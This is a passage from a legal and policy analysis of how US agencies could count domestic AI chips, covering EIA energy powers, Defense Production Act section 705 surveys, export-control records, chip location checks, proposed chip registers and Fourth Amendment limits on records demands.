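EIA would have decent replies. The 1977 law that created the agency put it in charge of data on "energy production, demand, and technology, and related economic and statistical information". The legal definition of energy information includes companies' capital investment and assets, where these relate to energy. Data centres use their electricity to run chips, and a forecaster who knew that a site still had H100s could predict a jump in demand when the owner replaced them with 120-kilowatt racks of B200s. EIA's survey of commercial buildings has also included questions on computers and servers. The new act adds a source of sales figures from electricity companies,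 but it does not repeal EIA's older power to question their customers, and electricity companies do not know which chips those customers have.

EIA would need to persuade a court that its reading of the statute is the better one. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

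EIA could probably compel companies to report the number of chips by model, because that bears directly on how much power a site can draw. Serial numbers, the name of the seller and the name of the customer renting the chips would be much harder to justify, because they don't affect electricity use. A warehouse of boxed chips uses almost no electricity and probably falls outside the statute. EIA's power therefore covers roughly what a defence planner would want to know, but not the details an export inspector needs. EIA has also promised to publish only aggregates, which would be a further difficulty for the inspector.

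Congress could remove the doubt with a new statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants it to order EIA to make reporting of data centres' electricity use mandatory, in a standard format. A bill now before Congress, H.R. 9183, would itself require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report the sites' environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would first ask an operator that failed to report to correct the failure. If the report was still missing six months after it was due, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay. A 2024 version of the bill would have made reporting voluntary.

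As described, the bill would require reports on environmental effects but would not explicitly require an inventory of chips. Its 50-megawatt threshold is also high. A data centre could hold about 35,000 H100s and stay below it, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. But a bill of this kind could require operators to report the number and model of their AI chips, and a company could then no longer object that the law was only about energy.

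## Defence powers to demand information from industry

EIA can ask about chips only as far as the answers bear on energy. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such restriction. It mainly concerns production, and lets the President, for example, put military orders ahead of a factory's other work or pay to expand an industry. But section 705 also lets the President demand information, and BIS has long used it to survey defence industries. Between 2023 and 2025, the US government tried to use section 705 to find the country's largest AI clusters.

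### What section 705 allows

Section 705, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the President to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require reports, make people keep records, inspect their books, premises or property, and question them under oath. The Code's *Definitions* section defines "person" to include individuals, companies, associations, and state and local governments. Read alone, this wording would let BIS demand information from anyone in the country who owns a chip.

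The government may demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the act, though the section leaves that judgement to the President's discretion. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support national defence. A compute census would most naturally rely on that sentence.

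The section also requires regulations that impose two conditions. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data. Epoch AI's estimates probably would not block an inquiry, since they come from a private group. EIA's planned survey could block one if EIA added a table of chips to its form, because a company could then tell BIS to get the numbers from EIA. BIS could fairly answer that the survey leaves out sites below 1 megawatt and that EIA has promised to publish only aggregates.

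If someone disobeys a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general law on federal fines raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000. That is about the price of six H100s in 2025, so a large cloud provider would worry more about a contempt order or a criminal charge against an executive than about the fine.

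If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information it provides unless the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This exception is broad, and the President alone decides when it applies. An official who wilfully discloses protected information faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

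### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The expiry clause, titled *Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code, exempts a few sections, including the one on reviewing foreign takeovers, but not section 705.

Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In autumn 1990 Congress extended the act by five days, then by another fifteen, and let it lapse until the following August. The act lapsed again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the annual defence policy act of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

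The current expiry date comes from a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaced 30 September with 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap, H.R. 6500, at the start of September, and according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), it extended defence production authorities along with many other programmes. Section 705 was therefore still in force on 5 December 2026, six days before it was due to expire.

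Another extension is likely. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reported in early December that negotiators were working on a funding package lasting into late March and might attach the annual defence policy bill to it. Either bill could set a new expiry date for the Defense Production Act, but the negotiators had not yet reached a deal and were arguing about the war in Iran. The House is also considering a longer-term bill, H.R. 7688, to "modernize and reauthorize" the act. A committee sent it to the full House in April, according to the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2026).

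If Congress missed the deadline, BIS could cite section 705, which gives the President the power "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, that wording would let BIS go on demanding information until December 2028. But the expiry clause ends nearly all of the part of the act that contains section 705, so a company could argue that the two-year phrase expires too. BIS could reply that the phrase would then never have any effect.

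Even if BIS won that argument, it would still need a purpose connected with administering the act, and after a lapse there would be little left to administer. The two extra years make most sense as time to investigate old violations, and would be a weak basis for starting a new census. A company that had wilfully ignored a survey before the lapse could still be prosecuted, because the act preserves prosecutions for earlier offences.

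Congress has sometimes backdated a renewal to cover a gap, as it did in 1991. Backdating could not make it a crime to have ignored a survey while the act was lapsed, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. An agency planning a census under section 705 would do better to send the forms and set the deadline while the act is clearly in force.

### How BIS surveys an industry

A 2012 executive order delegated the President's powers under this part of the act to the heads of agencies, and the Commerce Department exercises its share through BIS. A survey often begins when another part of government, such as the Air Force or NASA, is worried about a supplier and asks for one. BIS and the sponsor agree on the scope, draft a questionnaire and test it on a few companies. The Paperwork Reduction Act also applies, so the questionnaire needs a control number from OMB. BIS then sends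 it out with a notice that the law requires an answer.

The questions typically cover what a company makes, who supplies it, how many people it employs and how quickly it could raise output. BIS reports the results to the sponsor and may publish a version without company names. It has done dozens of these studies since the 1980s, on subjects from rocket engines to circuit boards. Most of them cover manufacturers. A compute census would mainly question companies that bought equipment, which is less common but has a recent precedent.

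In January 2024 BIS began a survey of how American companies use older types of chip made in China. The results, published that December, showed that about half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. Companies would find a compute census easier to answer, because they generally know whether they own AI chips that cost $30,000 each.

BIS can send this kind of survey without a new executive order or rule. It would need a defined purpose, an approved form and a list of companies to survey.

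### The chip inventories of 2021

In September 2021, when a chip shortage was closing car factories, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to voluntarily report their stocks, orders and delivery times. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies did not respond, the department might have to compel them, and officials were considering using the Defense Production Act to do so.

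The warning seems to have worked, as more than 150 companies and other organisations had responded by the November deadline. They included large Asian chipmakers, some of which had worried about revealing their customers. In January 2022 the department reported that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. The department never used its power to compel answers, so no company had a reason to ask a court whether a shortage that mostly hurt carmakers was closely enough related to national defence.

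The episode suggests that a compute census could learn a good deal from the largest companies if the government asked them first and used section 705 only if they refused. These companies have reputations to protect and want to stay on good terms with the department that controls their exports. But the department was looking for shortages, which customers had good reason to report, and holders of compute have less to gain from describing their stocks.

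### The AI reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order cited the Defense Production Act and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require two sets of reports. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to describe their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The second set was in effect a register of the largest holdings, because anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

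BIS began with a pilot survey of leading developers in early 2024. In September it proposed the permanent rule on quarterly reports, which would also have covered training runs and clusters that companies planned for the next six months. BIS would then send each company questions to answer within 30 days. The executive order's interim definition of a cluster had covered only machines in a single data centre. The proposal dropped that restriction, so companies would have found it harder to avoid reporting by spreading one cluster over several buildings. The threshold was still very high, at about 101,000 H100s measured by 16-bit speed.

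BIS gave a military justification, arguing that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models for equipment, intelligence and cyber defence, so the government needed to know what American companies could build and whether the models were reliable. Critics thought the act was a poor fit because Congress had written it to get goods made, and the government was using it to supervise a technology that companies were already producing as fast as they could.

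The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS had not finalised the rule, so no company has to file the quarterly reports it proposed.

Revoking the order did not change section 705. BIS kept its older authority to survey industries, and a later President could revive the scheme with a new order. The 2024 proposal therefore failed for political reasons, and no court considered whether it was lawful.

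### Could BIS order a compute census today?

The case for an immediate census is that BIS needs no new law to conduct one. On this argument, every holder of AI compute is a "person"; the compute is part of the industrial base that supports national defence, so counting it is a study of that base's capabilities; and no other agency has adequate figures.

The claim about national defence is easy to defend for the largest companies. The act defines the term to include military and energy production, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have all sold cloud services to the US military under a contract programme worth up to $9 billion. The definition of the domestic industrial base also includes companies that the government would "reasonably" expect to supply defence needs in an emergency, so BIS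 can look beyond current contractors and ask any of these companies about spare capacity.

Presidents have interpreted the term broadly. Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a Hudson Institute report, that the government has used the act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely related to defence. In October 2026 the administration declared petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defence, according to the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). That determination concerned subsidies and purchases under a different section. Grabow (2026) objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute.

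Grabow's complaint applies to a census to some extent. If compute qualifies as relevant to defence because the army might one day need it, so do lorries, warehouses and most of the economy. But asking a company what it owns is much less intrusive than directing what it makes, and a study of industrial capability requires information from companies. A census is harder to justify for smaller holders, because their chips would make less difference to any military plan.

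It is harder to argue that section 705 supports a permanent register. BIS could point out that the section allows the President to act "by regulation" and to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", all of which fit a continuing duty. AI hardware also changes so quickly that a two-year-old study would be of little use. A company would answer that the 2003 sentence refers to "studies", which have a defined scope and end with a report. A permanent duty to notify the government of every large cluster looks more like regulation of an industry than a study.

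BIS could reduce the risk by running a separate survey each year, with its own stated purpose and a published assessment. Limiting the survey to hardware would also help. The 2024 proposal's questions about safety tests invited the objection that BIS was regulating AI models, whereas the number of working chips in the country is a straightforward measure of industrial capacity. A rule requiring holders to report every sale or movement of a chip would be the most open to challenge, because planners do not need that much detail.

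The intended use of the information matters too. Export enforcement has its own statute, and BIS would have trouble presenting a search for smuggled chips as a study of industrial capability. A register meant to enforce limits on AI training would be even harder to justify under the act, which exists largely to increase the supply of things the country needs for defence, because the register would help officials restrict supply. The government could argue that preventing an AI disaster is homeland security or protects critical infrastructure, but the act describes homeland security mainly in terms of terrorist attacks.

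A company would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a ban on evictions that health officials had based on a 1944 law about controlling disease. The law allowed "other measures", but the examples it listed were measures such as fumigation and pest control. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the agency shift the country's power generation away from coal.

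Courts can apply this kind of scrutiny to national security statutes too. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

A one-off survey is very different from any of these cases. It would take some staff time at each company but would not prohibit anything. Congress also gave the power to collect information expressly and in broad terms, and has known for decades that BIS uses it. The doctrine would become a serious threat if the government made registration a condition of owning chips, or openly built the register as the first stage of a licensing system. A court might then ask whether Congress meant a sentence about industry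 studies to authorise that much control over AI.

BIS could probably require large holders to complete a single census, and perhaps to repeat it. A permanent register of all holders would need a new statute to be reasonably safe from legal challenge. Any demand would also have to satisfy the constitutional limits on subpoenas and inspections.

### A cloud provider, a university and a hobbyist

A hyperscale cloud provider is the easiest case because it sells to the government, its data centres are plausibly critical infrastructure, and it could supply capacity in a war. BIS could very likely compel it to report how many chips of each model it operates in the country, where they are and how much of the capacity the government could use in an emergency. A demand for the names of all its customers would be harder to justify, although BIS could ask how much capacity goes to defence contractors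 or is committed to long leases. The company's strongest objection would be to reporting every quarter.

The economic census leaves out universities, but section 705 covers them, including one that uses 300 H100s for climate research. A private university is a corporation or an association, and a state university is part of a state government or one of its agencies, so both are "persons".

The university could argue that it is not part of the industrial base, because the act defines a "domestic source" as a "business concern" and builds its definition of the "domestic industrial base" on that term. BIS would reply that section 705 uses a different phrase, "the United States industrial base", which the act leaves undefined. BIS's argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed, and it would be stronger if the university did military research or rented its spare capacity to companies. BIS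 might avoid the dispute by getting the figures from the federal agencies that pay for university computers, which could make reporting a condition of their grants.

The hobbyist has four RTX 4090s in a spare bedroom, with about as much capacity as 1.3 H100s. An individual counts as a "person" under the act. The act's exclusion of "private dwelling houses" does not protect the hobbyist, because it is part of the definition of "facilities" and section 705 covers "premises or property". BIS would still struggle to explain how four gaming cards bear on the country's ability to fight a war. It might argue that millions of such cards add up, but a planner could estimate their number from sales figures without making every owner file a return. The criminal penalty would also be of little use, because it applies only to wilful refusals and a hobbyist who had never heard of the rule would have a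 good defence.

The answer could change if the hobbyist bought 20 H100s and rented them out online. That is a business supplying computing services, even if one person runs it from a garage. BIS could more plausibly include it in a study of the industry, but would still have to find it.

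## Records from chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity companies

An agency that could collect records from chip sellers and electricity companies could count much of the country's compute without sending a form to anyone who holds it. For example, a person renting out 20 H100s from a garage is on no government list, but the seller probably still has the invoice, and the electricity company has meter readings showing that the house uses as much power as about 20 others.

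### Sales and warranty records

Chip makers' sales records are the closest thing to a list of existing AI chips. They show the model, the number sold, the date and the buyer, and can usually be matched to serial numbers. A few companies design nearly all the AI chips in American data centres, so an agency would have to question perhaps a dozen firms instead of thousands.

No general rule requires chip sellers, cloud providers or electricity companies to report domestic sales to the government. BIS could demand the figures for an industry study under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, while that section is in force. It would have a stronger case for this demand than for one made to the holders of compute, because it has surveyed suppliers like chip makers for decades. OMB would have to approve the questions.

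The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately lets BIS require reports and inspect records to enforce export controls, and BIS regulations make exporters keep their records for five years. BIS could ask about a domestic sale while investigating whether the chips later went abroad. But domestic sales are not exports, so it would be stretching the act to demand every domestic invoice just to total the sales.

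The first buyer of an AI chip is often not the company that ends up holding it. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders, which may sell to a distributor, which may sell to a drug-design company in Virginia. To trace 256 chips to that company, an agency might need to match serial numbers across the ledgers of Nvidia, the server builder and the distributor. Google, by contrast, installs most of its TPUs in its own data centres. Those chips have no sales records, so an agency would need Google's inventory or its orders from the factories.

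Warranty records can fill part of the gap. When the drug company returns a faulty chip, the manufacturer learns who had it and which chip replaced it. But if one chip in twenty failed each year, the manufacturer would learn about only 13 of the 256 chips a year. Someone with smuggled chips is also unlikely to ask for a repair.

Manufacturers also check on their customers, though they have a commercial interest in the result. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. By then, American and Singaporean officials had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, which Megaspeed denies. A government that relied on a seller's count would want to verify part of it.

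### Customs entries and export licences

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so those used in the United States are usually imported, either on their own or inside servers. The importer files an entry with US Customs and Border Protection that gives the type of goods, their value and where they came from. The importer must also keep the invoices, generally for five years, and customs officers can demand to see them.

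The customs entry is of limited use because tariff codes group AI servers with other computers. An official looking only at the code could not tell eight H100s from a rack of hard drives. The invoice would normally show the difference, but someone would have to collect and read it. The government could create a separate statistical code for AI chips and the servers that contain them without changing any tariff.

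Even with a better code, customs data would show what arrived and who imported it, but not where it went next. The importer may be a server maker that sells to hundreds of customers. Chips that were made, packaged and installed in the United States would not appear in the data.

Export licences contain more detail, since an application names the buyer, the product and the quantity. They mostly describe chips leaving the country, but one recent policy also produces a figure for chips that stay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license some less powerful AI chips for export to China, but capped those shipments at 50 percent of the same product's shipments to American customers. BIS needs the American figure to apply the cap.

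That gives BIS a domestic sales total for some products without a survey. But the total covers only products that a company wants to sell to China under the policy, so it leaves out the fastest chips. It also doesn't identify the American buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects some information even earlier, from the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires these factories to report transactions with newer customers, who might be acting for a Chinese company. The reports could alert officials to a chip designer they had never heard of, but they were not meant to measure the output of established firms such as Nvidia, which accounts for far more of the compute.

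### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. A provider would have had to find out whether each customer, or the account's real owner, was foreign, and to record foreign customers' details, such as name, address, means of payment and IP address. It would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of its services ran similar checks, and to certify its compliance to the department every year.

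The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department if it knew that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in Executive Order 14110. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in force, so the department could still finish the part on identity checks.

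Its legal position would be fairly good. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, but the act expressly lets the President require people to keep records of the foreign transactions it covers and to hand them over. Its text therefore supports record-keeping rules more clearly than it supported tariffs.

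The proposal would have done little to help the government count compute. Each provider would have kept a list of its foreign customers, without having to say how many chips any of them used. A provider that rented 100,000 chips entirely to Americans would have had to check that its customers were American, but the government would have learned nothing about the chips. To count them, the government needs the provider's own inventory, which the provider can give without opening customers' files.

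### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took that view in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could apparently rent them in Malaysia instead.

BIS published a rule on 19 November 2026 that is meant to stop this. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre will give such companies more than 12 million TPP. Data centres already above that limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

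Most of the new records will come from customer checks. A chip exporter has to find out how the foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks have to be quite broad because the rule also covers, for example, a Japanese customer training a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight explain.

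BIS does not automatically receive this information. The exporter must "obtain and be able to provide" it, so it stays in the exporter's files until an official asks for it. Those files will mainly cover customers. A data centre near the threshold will have to track how much capacity each group of related customers uses, but one with no Chinese customers has no such reason to track use.

The online report for recommender systems comes closer to a count. These systems choose which products or videos to show someone. The rule exempts computing power used only for that purpose, so a system that also wrote product descriptions would not qualify for the exemption. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the supplier must file a report naming the customer, the total TPP provided and the checks performed. A report might, for example, list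 a Chinese online retailer as using 20 million TPP in Singapore.

It is hard to guess how many reports BIS will get. The law firm Katten notes that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption, since it says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

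Another part of the rule will produce proper inventories, though only of new shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks smuggling is more likely. They don't need one if the recipient belongs to an American company, but they must then report each month's shipments to BIS. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. With these reports and the licences, BIS should have a record of nearly every new lawful shipment to the five countries.

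Companies have good reason to take this paperwork seriously. Violating export controls can bring a civil penalty of about $370,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, according to an advisory on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. The worst criminal cases can lead to 20 years in prison.

BIS will learn little from this about chips in the United States, and will have a better record of new chips in Malaysia than in Ohio. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so an American cloud provider could install a million chips at home without reporting any of them. The National Law Review points out that the rule does not by its terms reach computing power rented from an American site, so a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it.

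The part of the rule on rented computing power may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose everything in the rule. If a court found that BIS lacked authority over remote access, it could strike down that control and leave the monthly reports in place, since these concern physical shipments, which BIS has always regulated.

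### Location checks on chips

Sales and export records describe a chip on the day it was shipped, but software can show where it is now. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programme. The company will require specialist AI cloud providers based outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, so that they can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

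The customer installs on its servers a small program that reads data about the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), on the two newest generations of chips the program also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It can monitor H100s, which are a generation older, but cannot run that check on them.

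One way to estimate a chip's location is to time its replies over the network, a method Nvidia was developing in 2025. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network could also delay a message from a nearby chip. The method also needs the cryptographic check to confirm that the right chip replied.

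Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, roughly the number in one very large training cluster and a small fraction of the chips Nvidia has sold. The new requirement applies only to foreign providers of one type, and Nvidia has not said when it will take effect. Chips still in their boxes send no data, and Tom's Hardware reported before the announcement that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

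The requirement is also a condition of doing business with Nvidia, which Nvidia could relax. Congress may replace it with a firmer one. The Chip Security Act would direct BIS to require a way of tracking the location of exported advanced chips. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in early December, so the tracking requirement was not yet law. As Mondaq describes it, the Chip Security Act covers exported chips, so it would not help with a domestic count either.

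### Electricity companies' large customers

Electricity companies know which sites use a lot of power. EIA's authority to question them is clearer than its authority to question data centres, because the 1974 act plainly covers companies engaged in "energy supply".

Electricity companies already give EIA many of the answers each year on Form 861, which records their sales. The form groups customers into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, so it combines a data centre's consumption with that of shops or factories. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act requires EIA to add computing sites to the form. Even then, the form will probably still give only totals, showing how much electricity a company sold to data centres in each state without listing the sites.

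The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has approved a register of individual large customers. 商傳媒 reports that utilities will have to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more on it, and links the requirement to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. The proposed reliability standards for computing loads would use the same threshold but apply only to sites supplied at more than 100 kilovolts. A 60-megawatt data centre supplied at a lower voltage could therefore be on the register but not covered by the standards.

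Utility billing may also produce a list of computing sites. The new act requires FERC to revise its transmission pricing policy so that these sites pay the extra costs they cause. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026) reports that FERC must propose rules within 90 days, by early March 2027, and may put these customers in a separate class. The act sets no minimum electricity consumption. To bill correctly, utilities would have to determine which customers are mainly in the business of computing, and an agency could then request that list.

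None of these lists would show how many AI chips a customer had. If the customer is a colocation firm, the utility may not know of the tenants who own the servers. Some data centres generate power for their own use, which does not appear in any company's sales records.

These lists would be most useful for finding sites. An agency could compare the 50-megawatt register with the replies to a chip survey and call the operators who had not answered. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

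### A register from factory to destruction

Some researchers would replace these separate records with a single register that tracks every AI chip for its whole life. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes an international register, in which makers and resellers would report each transfer so that officials would know how many chips every country and company had.

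The manufacturer would start each chip's entry with its serial number and model. When it sold the chip to a server maker, both companies would confirm the transfer, as would the buyer and seller in each later sale. The holder would report any move to a new site, and a repair shop would record any replacement. The entry would close only when someone certified that the chip had been destroyed. Because both parties must confirm each transfer, a company that had smuggled chips out could not record a false sale unless the supposed buyer agreed to confirm it.

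The draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would place a duty of this kind on governments. Each country would declare its clusters above the 16-H100 limit to an international body, giving the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. The country would also have to keep the declaration up to date and give notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors confirmed that it had been destroyed. A government that signed would still need a domestic law to get the information from companies.

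Cost is the weakest objection to registering expensive chips. EIA values the time spent on its data-centre form at about $95 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute entry costs $8, so recording four transfers between the factory and the data centre would add $32 to a chip that sells for $30,000. Large companies would pay far less per chip because they would upload files covering thousands at once. For a $1,600 gaming GPU, $32 would be 2 percent of the price, and there are many millions of these GPUs. A register would have to leave most of them out, which would again let someone avoid being counted by filling a warehouse with gaming cards.

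Resale is harder to regulate. A cloud provider replacing its H100s after five years may sell them through a broker to dozens of small buyers, some of whom will never have heard of the register. If the law punishes only the seller, buyers have little reason to check that the entry is correct. If it also punishes buyers, an honest laboratory could be unable to resell its chips lawfully because someone three sales earlier forgot to file a form. That risk would lower the price of used chips, and those who depend on cheap used chips are mostly universities and small firms.

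The register would also start without the millions of chips already in use, and the government would again have to rely on holders to report them. It could instead register only new chips, which Barnett thinks are easier to track, and wait for the old ones to wear out. That would take years, and in the meantime anyone caught with an unregistered chip could say it was an old one, unless the manufacturer's records showed when it was made.

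Privacy objections depend a good deal on who keeps the records. A central database would be useful to thieves and competitors, but under American gun law, dealers keep their own sales records. When the police recover a gun, federal officials trace it by asking the manufacturer, then the distributor, then the shop. In 1986 Congress barred officials from using these record-keeping rules to set up a central register of gun owners. A similar system for chips would let an export inspector trace a suspicious chip by its serial number from the factory to its last recorded buyer. Officials could not use it to count the chips in the country unless companies also had to report totals.

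## Demands for a firm's own records and entry to its premises

Sellers' and electricity companies' records can show roughly where AI chips went. To get a reliable count, an agency will usually have to question the companies that operate the chips, and it may want to inspect their premises. The Fourth Amendment limits both. It protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and the Supreme Court has applied it to companies for more than a century.

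In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Court held that a corporation could object to an unreasonable demand for its papers. Prosecutors had ordered a supplier to the tobacco trade to produce its contracts and correspondence with a long list of other firms, and the Court found the order too broad. But companies have less privacy than people do at home, and officials can usually look at what is visible from outside. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court decided that environmental officials did not conduct a search when they photographed a chemical plant from an aircraft. An official could count the cooling units on a data centre's roof in the same way.

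An agency can require a company to write a report, order it to produce records it already has, or enter its building. Courts are fairly lenient toward demands for reports and records, provided the agency has a proper purpose, but they are much stricter about entry.

### Reports and records

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a Labor Department official had subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to check whether they were obeying federal wage and hour law. The publishers objected that the official had no evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court held that the official needed none, as long as Congress had authorised the investigation for a lawful purpose, the records were relevant, and the demand was not too broad or vague. Nobody had entered the publishers' offices, and the publishers could contest the subpoena in court before handing anything over.

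*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) extended this approach to reports. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and later told them to file reports showing how they had complied, which meant writing new documents instead of copying old ones. The Court upheld the demand and said it would have done so even if the commission had acted out of "official curiosity". It required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

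A question about how many H100s a company operated on 31 December is definite, but authority and relevance depend on the statute the agency uses. If EIA used its energy powers to ask who was renting the chips, for example, a company could object on both grounds.

Those cases concerned particular investigations, whereas a census would cover thousands of companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is closer to a census. A 1970 law allowed the Treasury to make banks report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Each report gave the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number. The Court upheld the requirement because the information was limited and sufficiently related to Congress's conclusion that people were misusing such transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant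 extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Court in *Shultz* judged the Treasury's actual regulations, not everything the statute might have allowed. That approach would help BIS, whose power under the Defense Production Act extends to any "person". If BIS sent large operators a short questionnaire, a court would probably assess the questionnaire without deciding how far the act could reach.

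In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a group of residents argued in a federal court in Texas that the questions in the 2000 census were an unreasonable search. The judge weighed the intrusion against the government's need for the answers, and found the intrusion limited because the Census Bureau had to keep individual answers confidential. An appeals court affirmed the ruling. That census asked some households about their income and plumbing, so a company would struggle to argue that its number of chips was too private to report. But an agency that planned to pass the answers to export inspectors could not rely on the same promise of confidentiality.

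### A chance to object before the penalty

Los Angeles required hotels to record details such as their guests' names, vehicles and methods of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked arrest on the spot, up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a business must have an opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the business faces a penalty for refusing.

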